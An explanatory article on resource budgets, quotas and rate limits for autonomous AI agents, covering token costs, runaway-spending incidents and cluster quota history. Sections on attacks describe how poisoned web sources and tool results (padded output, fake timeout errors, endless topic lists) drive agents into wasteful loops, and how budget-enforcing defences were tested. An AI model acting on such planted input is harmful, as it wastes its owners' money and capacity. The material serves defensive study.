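# Resource quotas and compute budgets for autonomous AI agents

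## What a resource budget for an AI agent is

A resource budget for an AI agent is the amount of a resource that the agent may use, on one task or over one period, before someone must authorise more. The resource can be money, processor time, searches on a paid service, or anything else the agent uses as it works. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between them.

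A person chatting with a language model reads each answer before typing the next question, and these pauses keep the bill small. An agent calls the model and its tools without such pauses until it finishes, fails or reaches a limit set beforehand. Model providers and software makers offer several kinds of limit with overlapping names, and an agent can stay within one kind while running up a bill its owner never agreed to.

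### How an agent runs and what it uses

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs any requested tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole record back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user. The loop itself does not fix how many times it repeats, and Bolin notes that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

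Providers count and bill the model's input and output in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. Codex sends the full record at every step, so the input grows even when each new result is short. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and every step adds *a* more, *n* calls send *nP* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step, fifty calls send 2.95 million tokens, and a hundred calls send 10.9 million, nearly four times as many.

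Two techniques lessen this effect. With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin says that computation then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. Caching requires an exact match, so changing the list of tools partway through can lose the benefit. The second technique, compaction, shortens the record of the conversation to keep it within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Codex does this when the record passes a set threshold. Compaction makes the next prompt shorter but does not restore any budget already used. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for the company's agent software, explicitly states that compaction resets the context length but not the usage counted toward the budget.

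*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks used, on average, about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round code reasoning task and about 1,200 times as many as a coding chat. Input tokens drove the cost, as one would expect from the loop, because most of the money goes to rereading.

Tokens are only part of what an agent uses. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes how a single request alternates among the remote model, outside web services and local tools. The local tools take processor time, memory and disk space on the host, the machine where the agent's commands run. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured two models on 144 coding tasks, found that this demand comes in unpredictable bursts lasting less than a second, and *AgentLens* (2026) describes a growing share of the cost as moving from the processors that run the model to the host. An owner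 who counts only tokens will not see a test suite that an agent has left running for six hours. The owner's bill also will not show the load that an agent puts on a free public website by fetching the same page ten thousand times, because someone else pays for it.

A budget is usually a list of amounts, one for each resource. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal limits for each task an agent takes on, lists tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of the loop, web searches, seconds of computing and dollars. Its examples include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds and $5. If *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the amount of resource *i* used by time *t*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the amount granted, then *c<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) must stay within *b<sub>i</sub>* for every *i*. Running out of any one resource ends the work, so an agent with $4 left still stops if it has used its 50 calls.

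### Budgets, quotas and rate limits

A rate limit caps use per unit of time. An agent limited to 10 calls a minute, at $0.05 a call, spends $30 an hour, or $720 a day, if it runs constantly at that limit. The total depends on how long the agent runs, so a rate limit caps the total only if something else caps the running time. A $50 budget would stop the same agent after 1,000 calls, or an hour and forty minutes.

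Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for customers who build on the company's Claude models, separates spend limits, which cap what an organisation can be charged in a month, from rate limits, which cap requests over a defined period and tokens per minute. The rate limits are generous because they are meant to manage capacity. The lowest standard figure for any model is 1,000 requests a minute, a hundred times the pace of the agent in the example. At five cents a request, an agent running at that speed would reach the $500 monthly cap of the smallest standard tier in ten minutes. Anthropic's limits on input tokens also exclude tokens read from the cache. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute, and a cache that supplies 80% of the input, can therefore process 10 million a minute and is still charged something for all of them.

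A quota is a share of a common pool assigned to one user, team or agent for a period. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one of its workspaces (a subdivision of the account) to 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever that workspace leaves unused. The quota protects the other workspaces from this one, but it does not guarantee this one 30,000, because Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and an organisation may set workspace limits that add up to more than its own. The quota also does little for people inside the workspace, because if one agent uses up its team's share, the team's other agents have to wait.

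When use reaches the figure, a hard limit stops the work, while a soft limit only warns or slows it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both kinds. A spend alert sends a notification while requests continue, and a hard spend limit makes further requests fail. If the agent in the example starts at six in the evening with a $50 alert, the notification goes out at 7:40. If nobody reads it until nine the next morning, the agent will have spent $450 by then. OpenAI warns that spending can also slightly exceed a hard limit before enforcement takes hold.

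A "budget" on a settings page may be a hard limit, which blocks further requests, or a soft threshold, which lets them continue. When OpenAI introduced spending caps for individual projects, Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the company's note beside the setting that requests above the cap would be rejected. He welcomed this as protection from "accidental bankruptcy" if one of his public demonstrations became popular. A user in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* later quoted OpenAI as saying that the monthly budget was now a soft threshold and that requests would continue without interruption. Anyone still relying on a budget set under the earlier wording no longer had a cap. OpenAI's current page has a separate switch for the hard limit.

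In Docker's software, every limit is optional, and a run has no declared budget by default. Leaving out a limit allows unlimited use.

### How much, as against what

A resource budget limits how much an agent may use and is separate from its permissions, which determine what it may do. Ye and Tan's contracts list the tools an agent may call in a set of skills, and the amounts it may use in a separate set of resource constraints. An agent with a contract for data analysis cannot call a payment service, even if it can technically reach the service and has money left in its budget.

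Permissions and budgets fail in different ways, so neither can replace the other. An agent with permission to delete files can delete an important one for less than a cent, and an agent that may only read web pages can exhaust the account without exceeding its permissions. The two controls sometimes overlap. In one experiment, Ye and Tan let a research agent make at most six web searches, which is a permission with a numerical limit. A budget of zero is also a ban. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, written for firms whose developers reach the models through one shared credential, treats a $0 cap this way, so it doesn't reset at the end of the day, week or month as other caps do.

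### What a budget is for

Anthropic says its limits are meant to reduce unintentional overspending and share resources fairly among users. Reducing overspending requires a ceiling on the total. Anthropic warns that when developers share a credential and have no individual caps, one runaway group of agents can spend an organisation's entire commitment. Recorded overruns, some accidental and some caused by attacks, support this. Fair sharing requires a quota, even in some cases where money is plentiful, because an agent that uses all the available capacity at noon delays everyone else who needs it then.

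A third purpose a budget can serve is to limit how much an agent can do before someone reviews its work. For this purpose, how the budget resets matters as much as the limit itself. When an organisation reaches its tier's monthly spend cap with Anthropic, for example, access pauses until midnight UTC on the first of the next month. This contains the cost well enough, but it is a weak check on the agent because the work can resume without anyone having asked what the agent was doing when it ran out. A budget meant as a check should require someone to examine the work before releasing more, and its unit should track the agent's actions (messages sent, files changed, rounds of the loop) at least as closely as its cost.

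### Disk quotas and travelling programs

Resource quotas are older than language models. Operators of shared computers had to divide processor time and disk space among users who had no reason to limit their own use. Two Australian universities, New South Wales and Sydney, ran an early disk quota scheme in the mid-1970s, and a later system from the University of Melbourne became part of Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system in the 1980s. Its user guide, *Users' view of disc quotas*, already uses the terms "soft limit" and "hard limit". A user who went over the soft limit got a warning, while at the hard limit, requests for more space failed. A user who ignored the warning and logged in over the soft limit too many times in a row, usually three, also got no more space until usage came back down.

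According to the guide, a hard stop can destroy a user's work. If a text editor reached the limit while saving, the failed save had most likely already emptied the old file, and a user who then quit could lose both the new changes and the earlier text. *AgentCgroup* points out a similar problem for agents, where killing and restarting one that has used too much memory wipes out the context it has built up.

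The closest predecessor of an agent's budget is the permit in Telescript, a system that the company General Magic sold in the 1990s. Telescript ran mobile agents, programs that could move from one computer to another over a network and continue running there. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, imagined them shopping for cameras and watching for delayed flights. Each agent carried a permit, which it could read but could not enlarge. The qualitative part of the permit covered the right to carry out a given instruction, such as creating another agent. The quantitative part set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes, and a maximum amount of computation, which White called the agent's allowance. Telescript blocked forbidden instructions and destroyed any agent that tried to exceed a quantitative limit.

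White's reason for the limits still applies today. Agents "typically operate unattended in servers", he wrote, where a user is less likely to notice that one has gone wrong than on a personal computer. He was concerned about both badly programmed and ill-intentioned agents. Because an agent's errors could hurt the computer it visited as well as its owner, the owner, the place it was visiting, and the operator of the surrounding group of computers could each issue it a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed.

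Two details remain especially relevant. An agent that created other agents had to share its own allowance with them, so it could not gain computing power by multiplying. *Info on Telescript*, another description of the system, calls secure permits crucial for stopping agents from cloning themselves until something crashed. An agent could also set a soft limit inside its hard one by placing a temporary, tighter permit on itself. If it breached that permit, the system notified it instead of destroying it. White's sample program, a shopping agent that waits in an online warehouse for a price to fall, limits itself to 90% of its time and computation while it shops, and keeps the last 10% to get home and report even if the errand takes longer than planned.

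Budgeting an agent's resources was easier in Telescript than in later systems. A single program, the Telescript engine, ran the agents on each computer and could therefore meter them, and a programmer had written each agent's procedure in advance. A present-day agent chooses its steps as it runs and uses resources from a model provider, a host machine and any number of outside services, each metered separately or not at all.

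Someone who sets a budget for such an agent therefore does best to start with how agents overrun, which shows which resources need a cap, and with how computing capacity differs from goods in a store, since an unused hour of processor time cannot be kept for tomorrow. The natural next choices are what to measure, how much to grant, where to enforce the limit, how to divide it among any agents that the first one starts, how to ration capacity when it is scarce, and how much to hold back for surges. The next step is to decide whether an agent that reaches its limit may continue, and who makes that decision. People can judge how much the budget contributes to safety, as distinct from saving resources, only after these questions are settled.

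## How agents overrun their budgets, by accident and by attack

An agent can overrun its budget without any fault if it works for longer than its owner expected, because it rereads its growing context at every turn. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 a turn reads 3.45 million tokens in fifty turns and 11.9 million in a hundred, including 218,000 on the hundredth turn.

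Caching greatly lowers the price. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) puts Anthropic's rate for cached input at a tenth of the normal one. If the cache works at every turn, the agent pays the full rate only for the 218,000 tokens it sends for the first time, and a tenth of that rate for the 11.68 million it resends. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens, the bill for a hundred turns falls from $35.70 to about $4.16, excluding the model's output and any fee for storing the cache. The cost still rises faster than the number of turns, since going from fifty turns to a hundred roughly triples the cached bill. Cache misses late in the run are also expensive. If the hundredth turn misses the cache, for example, it costs as much as nine cached turns of the same length.

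An owner can calculate all this in advance and budget for it. The overruns people report usually involve something else going wrong.

### What users have reported

Khan, an independent researcher, collected such reports from GitHub, where software projects host their code and users file public bug reports and requests called "issues". The collection covers 21 projects for building or running agents. Each had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either offered some limit on cost or tokens or had an issue about runaway spending. Khan searched their issues for words such as "budget", "runaway", "infinite loop" and "base64", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. To qualify, an issue had to include a stated loss or a jump in token use, a description of how the failure happened, or an acknowledgement of the problem by a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project).

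Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. The other 47 are supporting entries, made up of 28 in which a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit that did not exist, and 5 borderline cases. The sums are mostly modest, and the largest, about $2,150 from a single user, dominates the catalogue's total. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that compacts the conversation. A second report of the same fault refers to at least ten more reports that users filed between August and December 2025.

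Khan sorts all 110 entries, and not only the confirmed incidents, into eight types:

| Type of failure | Entries | Projects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent repeats a failing step and pays for every attempt |
| Poor visibility of cost | 22 | 9 | The owner's software shows too little use, or none |
| Context growth | 13 | 7 | The record sent to the model swells |
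| Storage growth | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 | The software has no working cap on the total |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 | Several sub-agents together spend more than the limit |
| Dropped settings | 6 | 3 | The software ignores a setting that the user has chosen |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | One file turns into a huge amount of input |

A retry loop begins when a tool call fails and the model responds to the error by making the same call again. If the cause is permanent, such as a wrong password, every later attempt fails in the same way. At 4 cents an attempt and one attempt every ten seconds, the agent spends $14.40 an hour, or about $346 a day. A cap on the size or price of a single call doesn't stop the loop, because each call is within the limit. Only a count that carries over from one attempt to the next can stop it. Retries can also multiply.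 If the model tries a step three times, and the underlying software library tries each call three times, one failing step produces nine calls.

Poor visibility doesn't add to spending, but it hides every other kind of overrun. Programs that track spending generally rely on the usage figure the provider returns with each answer. Khan cites four reports about Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, in which this figure was missing or wrong. If a program cancels an answer partway through, it may never receive the final message containing the usage figure. Models that reason at length before answering make the undercount larger, because the provider also bills for reasoning tokens that do not appear in the answer, and these can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible output. A budget check that uses incomplete figures will keep approving calls after the budget has been spent.

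Context growth becomes a failure when something adds far more to the record than the steady few thousand tokens a turn. In DSPy, a library that tunes prompts automatically, the tuning step built prompts from training data and overshot by 70%. In Mastra, another toolkit, a component that observed the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call. A single image overflowed the context 31-fold after the software converted it into a long string of characters. The obvious remedy is to cut the record down, but an agent that has lost part of its record may continue working from wrong assumptions about what it has done. A maintainer of smolagents, a small agent library, said the project decided against truncating steps because that "would introduce silent errors".

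When an agent delegates to several sub-agents at once, they can exceed its budget even if each one checks the balance first. Suppose an agent has $1 left and starts three sub-agents that share the money. Each one sees the $1 balance and makes a call that costs 60 cents. The software doesn't subtract the cost of a call until the answer comes back, so all three calls go through, and the sub-agents spend $1.80. Khan, who wrote budget software to prevent this, reproduced the fault in all 30 trials of an unprotected version.

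When software has no budget control, owners often limit the number of steps instead. This caps the number of calls but not the spending, because the price of a call can vary enormously. Dropped settings, which the program accepts without an error and then ignores, are harder to notice because the owner has configured them correctly. In one entry, the program ignored the maximum number of retries, so the case is also a retry loop.

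### How far the catalogue can be trusted

These overlaps make the eight counts unreliable. A second person independently sorted the entries, and the two raters agreed moderately on type (kappa 0.44). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Only poor visibility (0.78) and media (0.65) were reliable categories. Elsewhere, the paper states that one person assigned the types and nobody re-coded them, which contradicts its report of a second rater. Khan calls the types exploratory and bases no claims on the exact numbers, and readers should treat the count of 27 retry loops as exploratory too.

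Agreement was much higher (0.837) on a simpler set of labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. The headline figure of 63 does not come directly from those labels, which mark 82 entries as bugs. Khan describes the division into 63 incidents and 47 supporting entries as a separate editorial grouping. The dates are also puzzling, because 15 of the 110 entries date from the first four months of 2026, but according to the paper, two rounds of searching in the summer and autumn of 2025 supplied 109 cases.

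The larger limitation is that Khan searched for failures, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Nobody knows how many agents ran without one. The catalogue covers English-language issues in popular open projects, with a third of the entries coming from LangChain and its sister projects, and it omits companies that keep their complaints private. The yearly counts rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents was growing too, so the counts don't show that the problem is getting worse.

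To check whether the keywords had created the pattern, Khan examined another 20 popular projects, chosen without filtering for budget trouble, and found candidate reports of it in 12. One person coded that whole sample, mostly from each issue's title and first comment. The evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that the same faults recur in software that different teams wrote independently, but not much more.

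Khan also observes that maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of a report, and that nobody prevented the overrun in any of the cases before a user had paid. The second observation is less informative than the first, because people rarely report overruns that cost them nothing, so a study based on reports would mostly miss them.

### The $47,000 loop

In the best-known overrun story, two of the four agents in a research system began asking each other for clarification in late 2025 and continued for eleven days, until the team received a bill for $47,000. The largest loss in Khan's catalogue is less than a twentieth of that amount. Ye and Tan open their paper on agent contracts with the story and present it as fact.

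Ye and Tan's only source for the incident is a November 2025 article on the website Tech Startups, credited to T. Kusireddy. A newsletter retelling, Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, gives the name as Teja Kusireddy and describes an engineer writing about their own system. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes the story to the company GetOnStack. After the incident, GetOnStack spent six weeks building monitoring and cost controls for itself, then began developing a platform to provide similar infrastructure to others.

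The versions differ on what the $47,000 covered. Ye and Tan and the newsletter attribute the whole bill to the loop. ZenML gives it as the total for four weeks, including eleven days when the loop ran undetected. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a first-person version reposted by Data Party THU, puts the weekly bill at $127 in the first week and $18,400 in the fourth. If the four weeks cost $47,000 in total, the middle two cost $28,473 together, so at least one of them cost more than $14,000.

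Spread over eleven days, $47,000 is about $3 a minute, which two agents could spend by making six calls a minute between them at 50 cents each. At the $3 per million tokens used above, 50 cents pays for reading a record of about 165,000 tokens without a cache, and the agent in the opening example reaches that size around its 74th turn. So the story is plausible, but it rests on a first-hand account from a company that was developing a product for this problem, and the retellings trace back to that account. It should count as an anecdote, not as a documented loss on a par with the issues Khan quotes.

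### Attacks that spend the victim's money

Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses to run up someone else's bill. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a community-maintained list of the ten most critical security risks in applications built on language models. One of these is "unbounded consumption", which SC Media defines as a lack of proper controls over how an application consumes resources. It rose from tenth in 2025, according to SC Media, to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The rise reflects growing concern, but the ranking does not measure the number of attacks.

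According to OWASP's entry, the growing record raises the cost of a turn from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the increase is linear, those hundred turns cost about $25, and eight such sessions cost more than $200. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, so an attacker can run up a large bill by keeping many long conversations open.

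Attackers can also use simpler methods, such as stealing a key and sending requests that its owner pays for. A carefully worded question can make a reasoning model think for far longer than it needs to. OWASP's term also covers people who send enormous numbers of queries to train a copy of the model on the answers.

An attacker may not need access to the account to run up an agent's bill, because the agent reads outside sources that the attacker can poison. Forcepoint, a data security company, simulated a research assistant told to follow up related topics. A poisoned source answered every lookup with a list of further topics, and the agent kept following them. Without a limit on calls or depth, it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second agent had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the run when tasks multiply too fast. It made one call,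 for $0.02.

Forcepoint's settings produced much of the contrast between 500 calls and one. The company capped the demonstration at 500 calls and set the price at two cents each, which gives the $10 total. With a ceiling of 5,000, the result would have been 5,000 to one and $100. The source was a simulated lookup, not a live website. Jyotika Singh, the researcher responsible, told SC Media that costs could go much higher without the ceiling, but that Forcepoint had not yet seen this attack in the real world. The simulation illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often a breaker this quick would interrupt a legitimate research job, which may also have to follow a long list of links.

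### A defence under test

Chen, Lyu and colleagues ran a fuller experiment in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026). Their attacker can alter anything the agent reads, including tool results, documents, database records and error messages, but cannot change the program that runs the agent, its budget records or its rules. The attack succeeds if the agent wastes tokens, even if it finishes its task. They tested three attacks. The first inserts useless text that stays in the agent's history, so the agent uses tokens to reread it at every turn. The second pads a tool's answer until it is enormous. The third returns false timeout errors, which prompt the agent to retry.

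Their defence places a controlling program between the agent and everything it uses. Before work begins, this program fixes a list of subtasks and their dependencies. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add a new one. Each subtask receives a token budget once, when it becomes ready. The program sets this budget 2% above a high estimate of demand from clean training runs, or 2% above the size of the subtask's first request if that is larger. An agent that restarts, makes a new plan or changes its name gets no extra tokens. The program checks completion against evidence such as order records, not the agent's own report. It then replaces the conversation from the finished subtask with a short structured summary, so less of any planted text reaches later subtasks.

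Every call goes through a gateway. Before sending a call, the gateway sets aside the most the call could use, *q*, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover that amount. Afterwards it records the actual use, *c*, and returns the difference to the budget. As long as *c* never exceeds *q*, total use cannot exceed the overall cap. This guarantee depends on the model provider respecting the maximum length of an answer and reporting use truthfully. Khan's entries on missing usage figures show that this is not always safe to assume. When a subtask runs out, a small separate reserve covers a limited number of attempts to recover.

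Chen and colleagues used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service and similar tasks in which an agent works through tools. They set the budgets on 354 training tasks, chose the remaining settings on 88 more, and tested on 127. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks without the defence. These are the results with Qwen3.8-Flash, the first of two models, with each attack at its heaviest setting:

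| Condition | Average tokens per task, undefended | Average tokens per task, defended | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 0 |
| Persistent text, up to 4 insertions | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 |
| Oversized tool result, 512 KiB | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 |
| False timeouts, up to 4 | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 |

The defence adds almost no overhead when there is no attack, and it works best against the oversized result, where it cuts token use by 77%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the other model, showed a similar reduction on that attack, from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. With the largest amount of persistent text, however, the defended Qwen agent completed 43% of its tasks, against 57% for the undefended one, a difference of about 18 tasks out of 127. An attacker who cannot drive up token use may therefore still be able to stop the agent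 from completing tasks. The differences of 3 and 5 points in completion rate amount to only four to six tasks and may be noise.

The experiment turned on nearly all of the defence at once, including limits on the size of tool results and summaries that clear away old text, so we can't tell how much of the 77% is due to token budgets. The attack with false errors was also mild. Four timeouts raised the undefended agent's use by 22%, and both agents had the same step limit and deadline. The experiment did not test a retry loop that runs all weekend, which would be closer to the reports in Khan's largest category. The attacks were also less extreme than some in the literature. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times.

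The method also needs tasks that someone can specify in advance and check against a database, such as a refund or a flight change. It is much less suited to open-ended research, where fan-out is most likely.

### Signs of each kind of overrun

An agent's spending per minute is the number of calls it makes per minute times the average number of tokens per call times the average price per token. When a bill jumps, an operator can learn a lot by checking which of the three changed.

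If the number of calls has risen, the log will show whether the agent is repeating itself. In a retry loop, the same call repeats with the same arguments and the same error, and the files or records the agent is supposed to be working on don't change. A loop between two agents can be harder to spot because they may word each message differently, but the messages accumulate without progress on the task. In a fan-out, the calls differ from one another, but the number of open subtopics or running sub-agents keeps growing. If total usage passes the limit by roughly the amount used by a few simultaneous calls and then stops rising, the sub-agents probably all checked the same balance before any of their usage was deducted.

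If calls grow steadily larger, the record is growing normally and the run has gone on for a long time. If they suddenly jump in size and stay large, the agent is probably rereading one oversized tool result or image each turn. A large bill for a short question and answer suggests hidden reasoning.

If the average price of a token rises while the other two stay the same, the cache has usually stopped working. The share of input that the provider reports as cached will have dropped at the same time, often because someone changed the instructions or the list of tools.

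Sometimes the invoice is too high even though none of the three appears to have changed. This indicates poor visibility, which the operator can detect only by regularly comparing the agent's own figures with the provider's bill. Dropped settings leave no trace until they matter, but the operator can easily test for them by setting a very low limit, starting a harmless task and checking whether it stops.

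Attacks and accidents produce the same patterns, so the operator has to look at how they started. A sudden rise in cost is suspicious if it follows a visit to a particular website or document and recurs in other runs that read the same source. If an API key is used when none of its owner's agents are running, it has probably been stolen. A completed task doesn't rule out an attack, because an agent can do its job and still waste most of the tokens it uses.

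These signs help only if someone looks at them. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Forcepoint advises setting budgets and tracing costs by key, user and team, which at least shows where to start. Singh considers assigning ownership harder than the technical part, because security teams seldom watch billing pages and finance departments seldom read prompts. If the $47,000 story is true, the loop ran for eleven days because nobody was responsible for noticing it.

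## How a compute pool differs from a physical stock

Agents can all stay within their budgets and still ask for more computing time than is available. Suppose ten teams share a cluster of 100 processors, which gives 72,000 processor-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator grants each team 7,200. Five teams use up their hours in the first 27 days. The other five save theirs for the last three days and then ask for all 36,000 hours, but the cluster can supply only 7,200 in that time, a fifth of what they want.

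The missing 28,800 hours were available earlier in the month. The cluster could supply 64,800 hours in the first 27 days, but the early teams used only 36,000, and the rest were lost while processors sat idle. A depot that started the month with 72,000 shells and issued 36,000 would still hold the other 36,000 on the last morning and could meet every late claim if transport allowed. The depot holds a stock, a quantity that stays until someone uses it, while the cluster is a pool, shared capacity that renews each hour and is lost if nobody uses it.

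A team with a balance of *B* processor-hours that can run on at most *r* processors needs at least *B*/*r* hours to use it. Even with the whole cluster to themselves, the five late teams would need 36,000/100 = 360 hours, or 15 days. A monthly total therefore needs a limit on rate as well. If the operator limits each team to 10 processors at a time, a team that starts with three days left can use at most 720 processor-hours. The five late teams can then use 3,600 between them, which the cluster can supply. They still lose nine-tenths of their shares, but the rate limit would have let them calculate that loss on the first of the month.

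A strict cap of 10 processors per team also wastes capacity, because the early teams can't use the processors that the late ones leave idle. An operator can avoid this by guaranteeing each team its 10 and lending out any that are idle, provided the processors can be taken back. Whether they can depends on several other differences between a cluster and a depot.

| | Shells in a depot | Processors in a cluster |
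|---|---|---|
| Unused amounts | Keep, often for years | Disappear hour by hour |
| Moving them | Slow, but possible over long distances | Almost instant inside the cluster; beyond it, the work has to move instead |
| Taking back a grant | Possible until someone fires the shells | Possible at any moment, but may destroy unfinished work |
| Promising the same thing twice | A mistake lasts until resupply | A mistake lasts until demand falls |
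| What use leaves behind | Almost nothing | The processor, free for the next job |
| Running out | An empty shelf | A queue |

### Keeping and moving capacity

Borg, the system that assigns Google's programs to machines, avoids the late-claims problem because its quotas limit how much a user's jobs can request at one time, not how much they can use in total. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) described the system after more than a decade of use. A quota usually lasted for months. The paper's example is 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority, in one named cell, until the end of July. (A cell is a set of machines managed as a unit, typically about 10,000 of them.) A user who left this quota idle all through June would still have 20 tebibytes in July, not 40, so users could not save up unused quota for a rush at the end.

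The quota named a cell because computing capacity can't be moved between distant sites; only the work can. Within a cell, Borg typically started a task about 25 seconds after a user submitted it, and most of that time went to installing the program. The consultancy BCG compares computing with oil, which is so easy to ship that the price of a barrel differs by only a few dollars between Houston and Rotterdam. Many computing jobs have to run where their data is, or close enough to users to respond in real time, and data transfer fees can cancel out any saving from running a job elsewhere, so a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models) in Virginia often can't substitute for one in Frankfurt.

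An organisation that adds up its free processors across all its sites will overstate what any one agent can use, so a quota should specify the site and type of machine it covers. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California separates machine types even within one supercomputer. According to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, a research project has one balance for ordinary processors and another for GPUs, and can't exchange them.

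### Promising capacity twice and taking it back

A cluster operator can promise the same processor to two teams and usually keep both promises, because the teams seldom need it at the same moment. If a depot promises the same artillery shell to two units and both ask for it, one goes without, even if they ask at different times.

Google used priorities to do this on a large scale. It limited production-priority quota to each cell's actual capacity, so a user whose job fitted within the quota could normally expect it to run. Production quota cost more than quota at lower priorities, but many users still bought more than they needed, to guard against a shortage as their products grew. Google responded by overselling quota at the lower priorities. Every user had unlimited quota at priority zero, but Borg could accept a job at that priority and then leave it waiting because no machine had room.

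Borg also lent out capacity that running jobs had requested but weren't using. It reserved the full amount requested for the first 300 seconds of a task, then gradually lowered the reservation towards actual use plus a safety margin and ran lower-priority work in the difference. About 20% of the workload in a typical cell ran in this reclaimed capacity. Using simulations of 15 cells, Verma and colleagues estimated that separating production work from everything else would take 20–30% more machines in the median case. To test whether Borg could lend more, Google cut the safety margin sharply in one working cell for a week, then used a middle setting for another week. Programs ran out of memory slightly more often, but Google adopted the middle setting in other cells.

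Overselling on this scale depends on preemption, which means stopping or pausing less important work to free capacity for more important work. When a new task didn't fit on its machine, Borg killed lower-priority tasks there, starting with the lowest, and put them back in the queue. Production tasks could not preempt one another, which prevented most chains of preemption. A task could request a warning to give it time to save its work, but the warning arrived only about 80% of the time. An agent running on borrowed capacity should therefore save its record and files as it goes rather than wait for a warning.

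Processors and memory also behave differently when a machine is overloaded. Borg could slow down a task that was using too much processor time and speed it up again later, but it generally couldn't take back memory or disk space without killing the task. An agent waiting for a reply from a remote model uses little processor time on its host but keeps its memory. If an agent reaches a limit on processor time, it can keep running more slowly. But if agents are allotted more memory than the machine has and all try to use their full share, something has to be killed.

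At NERSC, a job in the "preempt" class gets two guaranteed hours at the full rate, after which more important work may interrupt it. NERSC deducts the remaining time from the project's balance at a quarter of the normal rate on GPU machines and half on ordinary ones. An uninterrupted ten-hour job on one GPU machine therefore uses 2 + 8 × 0.25 = 4 hours of the balance instead of 10. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's GPU-sharing software, only low-priority work may borrow idle GPUs from other teams' pools, and only low-priority work may be interrupted. Low-priority work can therefore start sooner than high-priority work if another team's pool has idle GPUs.

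Some operators choose not to use preemption. The Swedish supercomputer centre NSC never stops a running job to make room for a more important one. It mostly starts jobs in order of priority, and a project's priority depends on how much it has run recently relative to the time it was granted. Not using preemption protects unfinished work, but someone who submits a job later may have to wait for other people's jobs to end.

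Giving a user priority later does not bring back computing time that has already passed. HTCondor's *User Priorities and Negotiation*, a manual for software that shares machines among users, describes two users with equal claims on 100 processors, one of whom arrives 48 hours after the other. The first user has the whole pool until then, a total of 4,800 processor-hours. The scheduler can then favour the latecomer by giving the first user less, but it cannot recover the 2,400 processor-hours that would have been the latecomer's half.

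These practices suggest that a company running many agents grant two kinds of quota. Agents that people are waiting for get a modest amount of guaranteed capacity, which the company never promises to two agents at once. Agents doing work that can wait get a much larger amount that the company may take back. The second kind suits an agent that tests old code overnight, but it is a poor choice for one moving customers' records between databases, because a sudden stop partway through may do more damage than a delay.

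### What comes back after use

A fired shell is used up, while a borrowed truck is returned after the job. Computing resembles both, because a processor-hour is used up but the processor is free as soon as the program stops. Other users lose only the time when they couldn't use the processor.

NERSC charges for the machine time that a job makes unavailable to other users. A job that occupies 100 machines but runs on only one is charged for all 100, because nobody else could use the other 99. If the job finishes early, NERSC charges only for the time it took, because the machines went back into the pool. When users book machines in advance, NERSC charges them for the entire booking, including any gaps when nothing is running.

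Under this rule, an agent has a reason to release what it isn't using. An agent that waits from six in the evening until nine the next morning for a person's approval uses almost no processor time. If it holds four machines for those fifteen hours, it keeps 60 machine-hours from other users, and a quota based only on processor activity would count almost none of them.

### A queue or an empty shelf

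When a depot runs out of shells, even a unit with a valid claim gets nothing until the next delivery, whereas jobs sent to a full compute cluster wait in a queue until their turn comes. An operator can also let a team keep running jobs after its quota has run out, provided that everyone else's jobs go first.

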